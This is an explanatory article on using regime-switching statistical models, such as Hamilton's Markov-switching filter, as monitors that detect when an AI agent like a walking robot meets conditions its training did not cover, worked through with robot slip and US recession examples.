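# Regime-switching models as monitors for AI agents in unfamiliar environments

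## What does it mean for an agent to face an environment its training did not cover?

A regime-switching model is a statistical model for a series of readings whose behaviour changes from time to time. It assumes that a few hidden conditions, called regimes, replace one another at random, and that each regime sets the probability distribution of the readings while it lasts. Economists use such models to date recessions and market crises. A monitor for an AI agent can use the same kind of model. The monitor is a separate program that reads signals from the running agent and is meant to raise an alarm when the agent's surroundings differ from those of its training.

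A four-legged delivery robot that learned to walk on dry and wet floors faces an environment its training did not cover when it steps onto ice. Its policy is the rule it learned for choosing each movement from its sensor readings. Its environment is whatever its movements act on and its sensors measure, mainly the floor. Dry floor and wet floor are two regimes because each produces its own pattern of foot slip. The engineers recorded the robot's foot slip on both floors and fitted the monitor to these recordings, called the reference data, which include no walking on ice.

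According to *Experience-Driven Continual Learning of Terrain Traversability for Quadruped Robots* (Bricarello, Soares and colleagues, 2026), a walking robot cannot tell how it will slip on the ground ahead from the ground's shape and appearance. Robots that walk without vision react even later, only once the terrain affects their contact with the ground or their body motion, according to *PROOF* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). So a robot gets its clearest evidence of ice through its feet, when it is already standing on the ice.

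### Two definitions

Researchers call unfamiliar environments "out-of-distribution", but they have used the term to mean several different things. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) gives two definitions, both based on the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of an acting agent. At each step the environment is in a state s, the agent takes an action a, and the transition function T gives the probability T(s′ | s, a) that the next state is s′.

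- In *state-based* out-of-distribution execution, the agent reaches a state that it met too rarely in training.
- In *environment-based* out-of-distribution execution, the agent works under a transition function that differs from the one in training: for some s and a, T(s′ | s, a) has changed. The agent still recognises the states and actions as the same.

One of their test environments, a simulated pendulum, can show both a changed transition function and rare states. The agent learned to control the pendulum with gravity set to 10. Resetting gravity to another value between 0.1 and 50 changes the transition function. Under the original gravity, very fast swings are rare states because a trained policy seldom lets the pendulum swing that fast.

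Under the state-based definition, Prashant and colleagues also count states whose outcome is nearly random whatever the agent does. This is odd because a random state can be familiar, such as a coin toss the agent has seen a thousand times.

Whether ice is a new state or a change in the transition function depends on what the engineers count as part of the state. If the state includes the friction of the floor, ice is a state that training never visited. If it includes only the robot's posture and speed, ice changes the transition function, because the same step from the same posture now leads somewhere else. A regime-switching model takes a middle course by treating friction as an unobserved part of the state that must be inferred from its effects.

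The two conditions also reinforce each other. An agent's actions help produce its future inputs, whereas an image classifier's inputs come from outside. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) put this difference at the centre of their benchmark for detectors in *OOD-RL-Bench*. The robot slips because the dynamics have changed, then leans at an angle it rarely reached in training.

Safety engineers set the boundary by writing down an operational design domain, the conditions for which they vouch that the system is safe. This domain can differ from what the system learned in training. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign reader built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the reader's domain, while a rare European sign is inside it, but the reader may never have learned the rare sign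 if it appears in only a few training images. A monitor fitted to reference data has no access to the specification, and it may flag both signs or neither.

### Which parts can change

A changed transition function is only one possibility. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, break a single step of interaction into the mechanisms that generate it, any of which can change:

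- the starting state: the robot begins its rounds on a ramp instead of a level floor;
- the dynamics: the floor turns to ice;
- the reward: the operator now values quiet steps over speed;
- the observations: dirt covers the camera.

They add a fifth, the machinery that carries out the policy, which belongs more to the agent than to its surroundings. A chip with lower numerical precision can change the agent's actions even when the policy stays the same.

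A change in observations alone can make an agent fail completely. In simulation, Wang and colleagues corrupted a walking robot's depth images without changing the ground. A policy that had not been trained to walk without vision completed none of its test runs on flat ground, slopes or stairs. Their full system, which stops using the camera when its images become unreliable, completed 95 to 100% of them.

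An agent's readings can change even when its environment has not. Wibowo and colleagues count no shift when obstacles move one cell at every step under a fixed rule, even though each scene looks different. The rule changes if the obstacles start jumping two cells. The robot's training covered both dry and wet floors, so moving from one to the other is a switch between known regimes, and a monitor that raised an alarm at every such switch would be useless.

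The environment can also change without changing the readings. In another of their examples, an agent starts on the left side of a room with probability 0.7, and its camera shows the correct side. Later, it starts on the left with probability 0.3, but the camera is mirrored, so the image still shows it on the left 70% of the time. A monitor that receives only these images cannot detect the change until the agent moves and its image travels the wrong way.

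### Three questions for a monitor

An operator may want to know which known regime is in force, whether the regime is new, or whether the agent is about to fail. These are separate questions, and for the robot the answers come apart:

| Situation | Closest known regime | Is the regime new? | Does the robot fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet corridor, normal pace | Wet | No | No |
| Wet corridor, a sharp turn the policy never mastered | Wet | No | Yes |
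| Level ice, slow pace | Wet | Yes | No |
| Ice on a ramp | Wet | Yes | Yes |

Some invented numbers show why the column of known regimes never changes. Suppose that the slip per step follows a normal distribution with a mean of 1 cm on dry floor and 2 cm on wet floor, and a standard deviation of 0.5 cm on both. On ice the mean is 3 cm. A reading of exactly 3 cm lies four standard deviations above the dry mean and two above the wet mean, so its probability density is proportional to e⁻⁸ under "dry" and e⁻² under "wet". If both floors were equally likely beforehand, the probability of "wet" is now

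e⁻² / (e⁻² + e⁻⁸) = 1 / (1 + e⁻⁶) ≈ 0.998.

That apparent near-certainty is wrong. The probabilities of the two regimes must add up to one, and ice is not among them, so the figure only shows that wet floor fits the reading better than dry. Whether either floor fits well depends on how improbable the reading is under the better of the two. On a wet floor, about one reading in 44 reaches 3 cm. One such reading means little, but ten in a row would be very hard to explain without a new kind of floor.

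Failure depends on things that neither calculation includes, such as the slope, the speed and the policy's skill. Mahato and Ren (2026) write in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* that in robotics an unusual observation may be harmless, while a familiar one may precede a failure. An operator choosing between a dry-floor gait and a wet-floor gait needs to know only the regime, but one who wants the robot to stop before it hurts somebody needs a forecast of failure, for which a novelty alarm is at best a substitute.

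### Measuring a monitor

The same numbers can illustrate the usual measures. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm at the first slip reading above a threshold, and successive readings are independent. The *mean time to false alarm* is the average number of readings before an alarm when nothing has changed (here, when the floor is still wet). The *detection delay* is the number of readings from the change (here, the first step on ice) to the alarm.

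| Threshold | Mean time to false alarm (wet floor) | Average detection delay (ice) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 cm | 44 readings | 2 readings |
| 3.5 cm | 741 readings | 6.3 readings |
| 4 cm | about 31,600 readings | 44 readings |

With this rule, raising the threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. At one reading per second, the lowest threshold gives a false alarm about every 44 seconds. The highest gives one in almost nine hours, but the robot walks on ice for 44 seconds before the alarm sounds and may well have fallen by then.

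*AUROC*, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal reading scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In this example, the AUROC for ice against wet floor is 0.92 in all three rows of the table. AUROC is therefore useful for comparing signals, but it is a poor predictor of how a monitor will perform in use. Mahato and Ren trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of OpenVLA, a robot policy that takes camera images and written instructions. Within failed episodes, the classifier identified the steps shortly before the failure with an AUROC of 0.972. With a threshold set for use, it still gave 3.32 warnings per episode when nothing had disturbed the camera. Some of those warnings may have been justified, since the policy failed 43 of 100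 undisturbed episodes, but few operators would keep using a monitor that gave so many.

Timing can also inflate the figure. If a score gradually rises during every episode and the changes always come late, later scores will be higher than earlier ones even when the monitor does not respond to the change. Mittag and colleagues therefore compare each score after a change with scores from undisturbed runs at the same time step.

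### Why the agent's own confidence is a poor guide

Many learned systems already produce some measure of their own certainty. Reading it would be easier than building a monitor, but it can be high even when the input is unfamiliar. A classifier trained on cats and dogs can label an aeroplane "dog" with high confidence if the aeroplane happens to share the features that separate dogs from cats. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this confidence concerns the choice between known labels, not whether the picture belongs to any of them. The paper reports tests of 14 image classifiers with confidence thresholds that let 95% of familiar images through. On average, the same thresholds let through more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones.

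More training does not solve this problem, and it can weaken one popular way of detecting unfamiliar inputs. That method measures how uncertain the model's parameters remain given the training data, on the assumption that this uncertainty is greater for unfamiliar inputs. As familiar data accumulate, the parameters become more certain and the uncertainty shrinks for all inputs, including unfamiliar ones. In a small test by Li and colleagues, detection got worse as the training set grew.

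Their models are image classifiers, which do not act. Prashant and colleagues found similar results for agents, though these depended on the kind of unfamiliarity. They compared their own detector with others, including UBOOD, which relies on the agent's uncertainty. Across four simulated tasks, UBOOD recognised rarely visited states fairly well, with AUROCs from 0.76 to 0.88, but scored only 0.38 to 0.67 when the physical parameters of the environment had changed. The lowest score, from a four-legged walker, is worse than guessing, because altered surroundings tended to look more normal than unaltered ones. Their own detector, which checks whether each transition resembles those seen in training, scored 0.70 to 0.86 on the same changes.

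When the robot first steps onto ice, its posture and speed are ordinary, so a network that estimates how well things are going receives ordinary inputs and returns an ordinary, confident estimate. Only the next state is unexpected, and the estimate did not account for it. Confidence can therefore help detect strange states, but it is a weak signal when familiar states begin to behave differently.

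### Where the methods come from

The tools for detecting such changes are much older than the agents. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page described one, now called the CUSUM (for "cumulative sum") chart, in "Continuous inspection schemes", a paper on quality control. A conventional control chart judges each sample from a production line separately, so it can easily miss a small, lasting shift; the lecture slides of the University of the Aegean's *Statistical Process Control* (2026) show one missing a shift of a fifth of a standard deviation. The CUSUM chart keeps a running total of the evidence for a change, resets it to zero whenever it turns negative and raises an alarm when it passes a threshold. Several slightly slippery steps can therefore trigger an alarm together even if none would alone.

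Page's chart detects a change but doesn't identify the new condition. Methods for doing that came from another line of work. Baum and Petrie (1966), in *Statistical Inference for Probabilistic Functions of Finite State Markov Chains*, studied a system that moves between a finite number of states with fixed probabilities, while an observer sees only readings that depend on the state. Statisticians such as Bickel and Ritov, who built on this work some thirty years later, call it a hidden Markov model. In 1989 the economist James Hamilton applied the idea to the business cycle, with a model in which the growth of American output switches between expansion and recession regimes that cannot be observed directly. In his version, the Markov-switching model, a reading may depend on earlier readings as well as on the regime. A model of a walking robot needs to include this dependence too, because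 a foot that slid on the last step affects how the next one lands.

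## How does a regime-switching model infer the current regime?

The clearest worked example is the dating of American recessions, the problem for which Hamilton (1989) built the Markov-switching model in *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series*. *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts* (Hamilton, 2016) presents a simpler version that leaves out the dependence on earlier growth figures and can be worked through by hand.

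### A model with two regimes

In each quarter t the economy is either in expansion (regime 1) or in recession (regime 2). Growth in that quarter is

yₜ = m₁ + εₜ in an expansion, or yₜ = m₂ + εₜ in a recession.

Here m₁ and m₂ are the mean growth rates of the two regimes, and εₜ is noise, drawn independently each quarter from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ². The regimes follow a Markov chain. If the economy is in regime i now, it will be in regime j next quarter with a fixed probability pᵢⱼ, whatever happened before.

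Hamilton uses this model to compute a recession index for the economics blog Econbrowser. The parameters that Hamilton gives in *The Econbrowser Recession Indicator Index* are a mean growth rate of 3.879% in expansions and −1.518% in recessions, with a variance of 10.18 in both, which is a standard deviation of about 3.2 percentage points. These are annual rates. Econbrowser's *Good news from the GDP report* defines the reading as 400 times the quarterly change in the natural logarithm of gross domestic product (GDP), so a reading of −2% means that output fell by about half a percent in three months. The transition probabilities are:

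| Regime this quarter | Expansion next quarter | Recession next quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion | 0.9437 | 0.0563 |
| Recession | 0.3036 | 0.6964 |

The probability of staying in a regime also fixes how long the regime lasts on average. Call the staying probability p and the expected length L. A regime that has just begun lasts at least one quarter. With probability p it continues, and since the chain keeps no record of the regime's age, the expected length from then on is L again. So L = 1 + pL, which gives

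L = 1 / (1 − p).

The chance that a regime ends is the same however long it has lasted, as Boldin (1996) notes in *A Check on the Robustness of Hamilton's Markov Switching Model Approach*. An expansion has a 0.0563 chance of ending each quarter, so it lasts 1/0.0563 ≈ 17.8 quarters on average, or nearly four and a half years. A recession has a 0.3036 chance of ending each quarter, so it lasts 1/0.3036 ≈ 3.3 quarters on average, or about ten months.

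### The filter

One quarter's growth figure rarely identifies the current regime, because the two regimes' distributions overlap. Output grew in 19 of the 45 postwar quarters that Hamilton counted as recession, and it shrank in 10 quarters of expansion. But regimes persist, so last quarter's regime is good evidence about this quarter's. The Hamilton filter combines that evidence with the new growth figure.

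Let r be the probability of recession after last quarter's figure. When the new figure y arrives, the filter takes three steps:

1. *Predict.* Before using y, work out the probability of recession this quarter: q = r × p₂₂ + (1 − r) × p₁₂. Either the economy was in recession and stayed there, or it was in expansion and has just left it.
2. *Weigh.* Multiply q by f₂(y), the density of the reading under recession, and 1 − q by f₁(y), its density under expansion.
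3. *Normalise.* Divide the recession product by the sum of both products. The result is the new r.

The sum in the last step is useful in itself. It is the *predictive density*, the density that the model gave to the reading before the reading arrived:

f(y) = q × f₂(y) + (1 − q) × f₁(y).

Its negative logarithm is called the *surprise*. The same calculation therefore gives a monitor that runs the filter both the probability of each known regime and a measure of how badly the reading fits all of them together.

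Suppose that the probability of recession stands at 0.05 and that growth then comes in at −2% for three quarters running. For the first of these quarters, the prediction is

q = 0.05 × 0.6964 + 0.95 × 0.0563 = 0.0883.

A normal density with variance 10.18 has a peak height of 1/√(2π × 10.18) = 0.1250, so the densities of the reading are

f₂(−2) = 0.1250 × exp(−(−2 + 1.518)² / 20.36) = 0.1236 under recession,

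f₁(−2) = 0.1250 × exp(−(−2 − 3.879)² / 20.36) = 0.0229 under expansion.

The products are 0.0883 × 0.1236 = 0.0109 and 0.9117 × 0.0229 = 0.0209. They add up to 0.0318, and the new probability of recession is 0.0109/0.0318 ≈ 0.34. Feeding this back in as r and repeating the steps gives the other two rows:

| Quarter of −2% growth | Predicted probability of recession | Probability after the reading | Predictive density | Surprise |
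|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.088 | 0.34 | 0.0318 | 3.45 |
| Second | 0.276 | 0.67 | 0.0507 | 2.98 |
| Third | 0.487 | 0.84 | 0.0720 | 2.63 |

The three readings of −2% are equally strong evidence of recession, since the probability density at −2% is 5.4 times as high in recession as in expansion. The probability of recession keeps rising because each quarter starts from a higher predicted probability. A reading of about 1.2%, halfway between the two regimes' means, would favour neither regime. Each percentage point below that multiplies the odds of recession by about 1.7, and each point above divides them by the same factor.

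In this example, the probability of recession levels off at about 0.90 and never reaches 1, however long the bad quarters continue. Before each new figure, the prediction step allows a 30% chance that the recession has just ended, and a reading of −2% is too mild to rule that out.

Surprise, by contrast, rises only briefly after a switch between known regimes. If growth in the first quarter had been 3.88%, which is ordinary for an expansion, the surprise would have been 2.15. The first reading of −2% has a surprise of 3.45, but by the third the surprise has fallen most of the way back, because the model now gives recession nearly even odds in advance. This helps when a monitor should not raise an alarm because a robot has walked from a dry floor onto a wet one. Surprise is calculated from a probability density, which depends on the units of the reading, so an operator can judge a value of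 3.45 only by comparing it with the surprises that ordinary readings produce.

The filter also takes little computation. In principle, the calculation covers every possible sequence of regimes, and for 100 quarters with two regimes there are about 10³⁰. The recursion gets the same answer with a number of operations that, according to Boldin, grows with n²T, where n is the number of regimes and T is the number of readings. For the same 100 quarters, that is about 400 operations.

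The calculation changes little with more regimes or more signals. Hamilton writes the regime probabilities as a list, multiplies it by the transition matrix, multiplies each entry by the density of the reading under that regime, and divides each result by their total. The reading can include several measurements and does not have to be normally distributed.

A reading can also depend on earlier readings, such as the slip of a foot that was already sliding. *Markov Switching* (Song and Woźniak, 2020) models this by giving each reading a mean of μ + βyₜ₋₁, where yₜ₋₁ is the previous reading and each regime has its own μ and β. The filter then works as before, with the densities centred on these means. In Hamilton's 1989 model, a reading depends on the previous regimes as well. The filter can handle this if the regimes are redefined as pairs, so that "wet now, dry a step ago" is one regime and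 two floors make four regimes.

### Revising earlier quarters

After the third bad quarter, the filter's 0.34 probability of recession in the first looks too low. Recessions persist, so if the economy is probably in recession now, it is more likely to have been in recession two quarters ago. *Smoothing* applies this reasoning backwards through the record. Song and Woźniak distinguish three probabilities for the regime at time t by the readings they use. The forecast probability uses readings up to t − 1, the filtered probability uses readings up to t, and the smoothed probability uses the whole record.

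Smoothing starts from the last quarter, where the filtered and smoothed probabilities are equal, and works back one quarter at a time. Let R be the smoothed probability of recession in the following quarter, and q the probability that the filter had predicted for that quarter. Then

smoothed r = r × [p₂₂ × R/q + p₂₁ × (1 − R)/(1 − q)].

If later readings made the next quarter's recession more likely than predicted, R/q is greater than 1 and pulls the earlier probability up. For the second quarter in the example,

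0.673 × [0.6964 × 0.837/0.487 + 0.3036 × 0.163/0.513] = 0.87.

Going back one more step raises the probability for the first bad quarter from 0.34 to 0.77. The probability for the quarter before it also rises, from 0.05 to 0.31.

The Econbrowser index uses a limited form of smoothing. Hamilton publishes each quarter's value only when the next quarter's figure is out, partly because the first GDP estimates are revised and partly because one extra reading improves the inference so much. In the example, waiting would change the first quarter's probability from 0.34 to 0.63. A monitor that must stop a robot before it falls can seldom wait, so it has to act on filtered probabilities. Smoothed probabilities are used to fit the model and to reconstruct an incident afterwards.

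### Fitting the parameters

The calculations so far assumed that the means, the variance and the transition probabilities were known. An economist who has only the growth figures must estimate them. Multiplying the predictive densities of all the readings gives the *likelihood*, the density of the whole record under a given set of parameters. For the three quarters above, the likelihood is 0.0318 × 0.0507 × 0.0720 ≈ 0.000116. Maximum-likelihood estimation searches for the parameters that make this product largest over the full record.

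A common way to search is the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm, which, as *State-Dependent Missingness in Hidden Markov Models* notes, also goes by the name Baum–Welch when the model is a hidden Markov model. It breaks a circular problem into two easy halves. If the regimes were known, the parameters would be simple averages, and if the parameters were known, smoothing would give the regimes. The algorithm alternates between them:

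1. Start from a guess at the parameters.
2. With that guess, compute the smoothed probability of each regime in every quarter, and of each pair of regimes in every two successive quarters.
3. Re-estimate each regime's mean as an average of all the readings, weighted by the smoothed probability of that regime. A quarter with a recession probability of 0.77 counts as 0.77 of an observation for the recession mean and 0.23 of one for the expansion mean. Re-estimate the variance with the same weights.
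4. Re-estimate each transition probability pᵢⱼ as the expected number of moves from i to j divided by the expected number of quarters in i from which a move could start.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the estimates no longer change.

No round can lower the likelihood. What comes out can be strikingly sensible. In the United States a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research decides by judgement when recessions began and ended. Hamilton sets the values implied by the committee's dates beside those that maximum likelihood found in the GDP figures for 1947 to 2004, without any dates:

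| | From the committee's dates | From GDP alone |
|---|---|---|
| Mean growth in expansions | 4.5% | 4.62% |
| Mean growth in recessions | −1.2% | −0.48% |
| Standard deviation | 3.5 | 3.34 |
| Probability that an expansion continues | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Probability that a recession continues | 0.78 | 0.74 |

This is fairly strong evidence that the two regimes match something economists already recognised. The largest gap is in mean growth during recessions, where there are far fewer readings to average.

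### What goes wrong in fitting

The likelihood can have several peaks, and the starting guess determines which one EM climbs to. Boldin refitted the 1989 model, with its four earlier growth figures, to revised data for 1952 to 1984. He recovered estimates close to the published ones only from particular starting values. Two other peaks were higher, and neither matched the usual division into expansions and recessions. At the highest peak, the "recession" regime always ended after one quarter. When he extended the data by as little as two years, the peak near the published estimates disappeared.

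The parameters that fit best may not describe the regimes the user had in mind. In a robot's slip readings, for example, the best-fitting second regime might be isolated stumbles instead of wet floor. A simpler model seems to help. When Boldin dropped the earlier growth figures, gave each regime its own variance and required every regime to last at least two quarters, he found a single peak in the likelihood, which did not move when he changed the sample period.

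The standard precaution is to fit the model from many starting points and keep the result with the highest likelihood, after checking that it makes sense. The number of starting points is chosen from experience. *A sticky Poisson Hidden Markov Model for solving the problem of over-segmentation*, which fits such models to the firing of brain cells, reports decent results with tens of random starts and little benefit beyond 100.

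Keeping the fit with the highest likelihood can go wrong if each regime has its own variance. If one regime's mean is exactly equal to a single reading, the density at that reading grows without limit as the regime's variance shrinks towards zero. The likelihood then also grows without limit, even though the regime describes only that reading. The Econbrowser model avoids this by using the same variance for both regimes.

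Another difficulty is that the numbering of the regimes is arbitrary, because swapping all the parameters of regime 1 with those of regime 2 leaves the likelihood unchanged. *Markov switching dynamic regression models*, a page in the statsmodels software documentation, gives an example using the US federal funds rate, the interest rate at which banks lend to one another overnight. In one fit, regime 1 had the lower average rate, 3.7% against 9.6%. When the previous quarter's rate was added as a predictor, regime 1 had the higher constant term. The regimes themselves also differed between the two fits, with their expected lengths falling from about 56 and 20 quarters to fewer than 8 each.

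If refitting the model swaps the regime labels, a robot that switches to its wet-floor gait whenever "regime 2" becomes likely could use the wrong gait on both wet and dry floors. Engineers can prevent this by sorting the regimes, for example by mean slip, but Song and Woźniak warn that an ordering rule works only if it does not distort the estimates. The predictive density does not depend on the labels, so an alarm based on surprise is unaffected.

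Rare regimes are hard to estimate whatever search procedure is used, because only readings from a regime can be used to estimate its parameters. Hamilton counts 11 American recessions since the Second World War, which together lasted about 50 quarters. He thinks this is enough data to estimate one or two parameters fairly well, and he advises letting only the most important ones, such as the mean and the variance, differ between regimes.

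The statsmodels documentation also has an example with less data, which fits a three-regime model to 222 quarters of the federal funds rate using 20 random starts. The estimated probability of staying in one of the regimes from one quarter to the next is practically zero. The fitted transition probabilities imply that this regime covers about four of the 222 quarters, yet it has four regression coefficients of its own. The software could not compute standard errors for two of the transition probabilities. The harder question of how many regimes a model should have belongs with the cases where conditions do not form a few clear groups.

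### From the economy to an agent

To turn the model into a monitor, the engineers replace GDP growth with a signal from the agent and quarters with time steps. For the delivery robot of the earlier example, the recipe is:

1. Finish training, so that the policy no longer changes.
2. Run the robot in its training environments, on dry floor, on wet floor and across the boundaries between them.
3. Record a signal at every step, here the slip of the feet, as the reference data.
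4. Fit the regime means, the variance and the transition probabilities to the recordings.
5. Freeze all of these parameters.
6. In deployment, run the filter on each new reading and pass on the regime probabilities and the surprise.

Unlike economists, the robot's engineers can record which regime they were observing, in this case which floor the robot was on. With these labels, they can fit the model without EM. They estimate the mean slip on wet floor by averaging the readings taken there, and the transition probabilities by counting crossings between floors. This avoids the problems of multiple peaks and swapped names, but those problems return when nobody recorded the conditions that matter, such as how worn the floor is.

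In the earlier example, the robot's slip averages 1 cm on dry floor and 2 cm on wet floor, with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. If the robot changed floors once in 100 steps on average during the recordings, both staying probabilities are 0.99. After the robot has walked on dry floor for a while, the probability of "wet" is 0.01. It then takes four steps, each with a slip of exactly 2 cm. The probability density of a 2 cm slip is e² ≈ 7.4 times as high under "wet" as under "dry", and the filter raises the probability of "wet" to 0.13, 0.54, 0.90 and then 0.98. Because floor changes are rare, a single slippery step isn't enough to make "wet" the more likely regime, but several in a row are.

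The fifth step of the recipe, freezing, keeps the reference fixed. If the monitor kept refitting in deployment, an hour on ice would gradually make ice one of its regimes, and the readings would no longer look unusual. Hamilton faced a similar problem with his index, whose parameters he used to re-estimate with every GDP release. Econbrowser's *Record-breaking drop in GDP* (2020) explains that he stopped because the pandemic quarter was so extreme that the refitted model would have given it its own regime.

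An offline variant does not need a running filter. Azzalini and Castellini fit one hidden Markov model to a robot's normal behaviour and another to the behaviour under examination, then measure the distance between the two models. In experiments with water-monitoring drones and robots that assist elderly people at home, statistical tests confirmed that this method can tell abnormal behaviour from normal. It needs enough behaviour to fit the second model, so it is better suited to inspecting a run afterwards than to triggering an emergency stop.

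### The assumptions

Some of the recipe's assumptions come with Hamilton's model:

- There is a fixed, finite number of regimes, and exactly one is in force at each step. The floor is dry or wet, never something in between.
- Each regime has one distribution of readings, of a known form, which stays the same for as long as the regime lasts and is the same on every return to it.
- The regimes differ in the signal the monitor reads. If wet floor changed the robot's grip but not its measured slip, the filter could not tell the floors apart.
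- Given the regime, and any earlier readings the model includes, the noise in one reading is independent of the noise in the next.
- The next regime depends only on the present one, with constant probabilities. A long stretch of dry floor makes wet floor neither more nor less likely at the next step.
- The switching is *exogenous*, meaning that it is independent of the noise in the readings. For the robot, this means that an unusually large slip does not itself help to bring about a change of floor, for instance by making the policy steer towards the carpet.

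Moving the fitted model from the training environments to deployment adds several more:

- Every condition the robot will meet is among the regimes in the reference data.
- The reference data contain enough steps on each floor, and enough crossings between floors, to estimate the parameters well.
- Floors alternate in deployment as often as they did during the recordings.
- The policy, the sensors and the processing of the signal remain as they were, so that the same floor still produces the same distribution of slip.

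## Can the model recognise a regime it has never seen?

The standard regime-switching model cannot recognise a regime it has never seen. Its probabilities always add up to one over the known regimes, which is why, in the earlier example, it gave a probability close to one that the robot was on wet floor when it was on ice.

The result even becomes more confident as the reading moves away from everything in the reference data. Suppose that two regimes have means m₁ and m₂ and the same variance σ². The logarithm of the ratio of their densities, called the log-likelihood ratio, is

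ln[f₂(y) / f₁(y)] = (m₁ − m₂)(m₁ + m₂ − 2y) / 2σ².

The log of the ratio of the two densities is a straight line in y. With the Econbrowser parameters, every percentage point of lower growth adds 0.53 to the evidence for recession over expansion, however low growth already is. Both densities shrink to almost nothing as growth falls, but dividing one by the other removes that information. If the regimes have different variances, the model assigns any sufficiently extreme reading, high or low, to the regime with the largest variance.

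### The second quarter of 2020

The pandemic provides a real example. The Bureau of Economic Analysis first estimated, in *Gross Domestic Product, 2nd Quarter 2020 (Advance Estimate) and Annual Update* (2020), that American GDP had fallen at an annual rate of 32.9% in the second quarter. A month later, its *Gross Domestic Product, 2nd Quarter 2020 (Second Estimate)* (2020) revised the figure to 31.7%, which doesn't affect what follows. According to Econbrowser, the fall was four times as large as any other quarterly fall since records began in 1947.

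With means of 3.879% and −1.518% and a variance of 10.18, the log-likelihood ratio of recession to expansion is

5.397 × (2.361 + 65.8) / 20.36 ≈ 18.1.

The reading is therefore about 70 million times as probable under recession as under expansion. Even if the predicted probability of recession had been 0.088, as in the first quarter of the earlier example, the filter would have assigned expansion a probability of about one in seven million.

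But the reading is also 31.4 percentage points, or 9.8 standard deviations, below the recession mean. The chance of a quarter this bad in a recession is about 4 in 10²³ under the model. The true mismatch is probably larger, because the official rate is compounded over four quarters. On the logarithmic scale used in Econbrowser's growth charts, the same reading is about −39.9%, or 12 standard deviations below the recession mean.

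The published index did not reflect any of this. Its value, released the same day, was a 97.1% probability that a recession had begun in the first quarter of 2020. The filter and one step of smoothing give nearly the same figure, 96.9%, from a recession probability of 0.05 at the end of 2019, the reported first-quarter fall of 5.0% and the second-quarter reading of −32.9%. Changing the second-quarter reading to −12% still gives 96.9%.

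The forced choice did no harm to the dating of recessions, since the index matched the recession that the committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research had already declared on June 8. But the quarter that the model labelled a recession differed from earlier recessions in kind as well as in size. In a severe recession, households usually cut back on durable goods while their spending on services stays fairly stable. In this quarter, as Econbrowser reported, durable spending hardly moved and spending on services fell at an annual rate of 43.5%. A government that used its usual recession measures because the index was at 97% would have been assuming that this recession resembled earlier ones, which the index did not test.

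### Refitting and freezing

Refitting the model would have given the pandemic quarter its own regime. The model has only two regimes, so all the ordinary expansions and recessions would have shared the other one, making an index of recessions useless. Hamilton mentions adding a third regime that holds only this quarter. A single reading is enough to estimate that regime's mean but not its spread.

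Hamilton froze the parameters instead, and he has given two different dates for the data used to estimate them. In an Econbrowser post of July 30, 2020, he wrote that he had fixed them at the values estimated as of the first quarter. In a later description of the index, he wrote that they were estimated "through 2020:Q2 data", which would include the pandemic quarter.

The parameters are more consistent with the earlier account. If the fit had included the second quarter and given it a class of its own, one of the two means would be near −33%, not −1.5%. If the fit had included the quarter among the ordinary recessions, its squared distance from their mean would have been about 985, which, spread over the 293 quarters since 1947, would have added roughly 3.4 to the variance. The published variance is 10.18, a little below the roughly 11.2 that Hamilton found for 1947 to 2004. The later wording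 may be a slip, or it may refer to the data available during the second quarter, when the newest GDP figure was for the first quarter.

Schorfheide and Song (2020) faced the same choice in *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*. They used a model of eleven economic series, without regimes, and compared parameters estimated on data up to the end of 2019 with parameters re-estimated as the pandemic figures came in. The older parameters gave more stable and more reasonable forecasts. They explain that if the pandemic was a huge shock to an economy that otherwise worked as before, the new observations are outliers and will distort the estimates. If it changed how the economy works, the old observations should be discounted instead, but two or three months of new data are too little to estimate a model with so many parameters.

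Freezing the parameters made the forecasts steadier but not accurate, since it keeps the reference fixed without adding information about the new conditions. On June 30, the median forecast with frozen parameters was that GDP would end the second quarter 15% below its level at the start of the year. The official figures published a month later imply a fall of nearly 11%.

### An alarm on surprise

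The simplest remedy is to raise an alarm when the surprise, which the filter already computes, exceeds a threshold. In the earlier example, the first quarter of −2% growth had a surprise of 3.45. From the same starting point, the pandemic quarter's −32.9% has a surprise of 52.9. Any threshold from about 10 to 50 would have separated the pandemic quarter from a mild recession.

Ice is less extreme. If the filter is already sure the floor is wet, the robot's slip readings have an average surprise of 0.73 on wet floor and 2.73 on ice. A typical ice reading of 3 cm has a surprise of 2.23, but wet floor also produces that reading now and then, so the monitor has to add up the evidence over several steps, as CUSUM and similar detectors do.

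A threshold on raw surprise also flags ordinary readings more often in noisy regimes. Suppose the robot also trained on gravel, where slip has a standard deviation of 2 cm instead of 0.5 cm. The wider spread lowers the density, so even a reading at the gravel mean has a surprise of 1.61. On a smooth floor, a reading must be about 1.7 standard deviations from the mean to be that surprising. Engineers can correct for this by computing the probability that the model would produce a reading at least as surprising as the one observed, and setting the threshold on that probability.

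A fault can also make readings fit the model too well. If the slip sensor jams at exactly 2 cm, every reading has a surprise of 0.23, well below the wet-floor average. An alarm that responds only to high surprise would not go off while the sensor is jammed, but an alarm for unusually low average surprise would detect the fault.

A surprise value also doesn't identify its cause. A camera flash, a stumble and a new kind of floor may all produce the same value on the first step. Schorfheide and Song met the same ambiguity between an outlier and a structural change, and only later readings can resolve it.

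### An extra "unknown" regime

Another remedy is to add a regime for everything the existing ones don't cover. The engineers give it a small probability of entry and a very wide density, so that no reading is wildly improbable under it. The filter then runs exactly as before.

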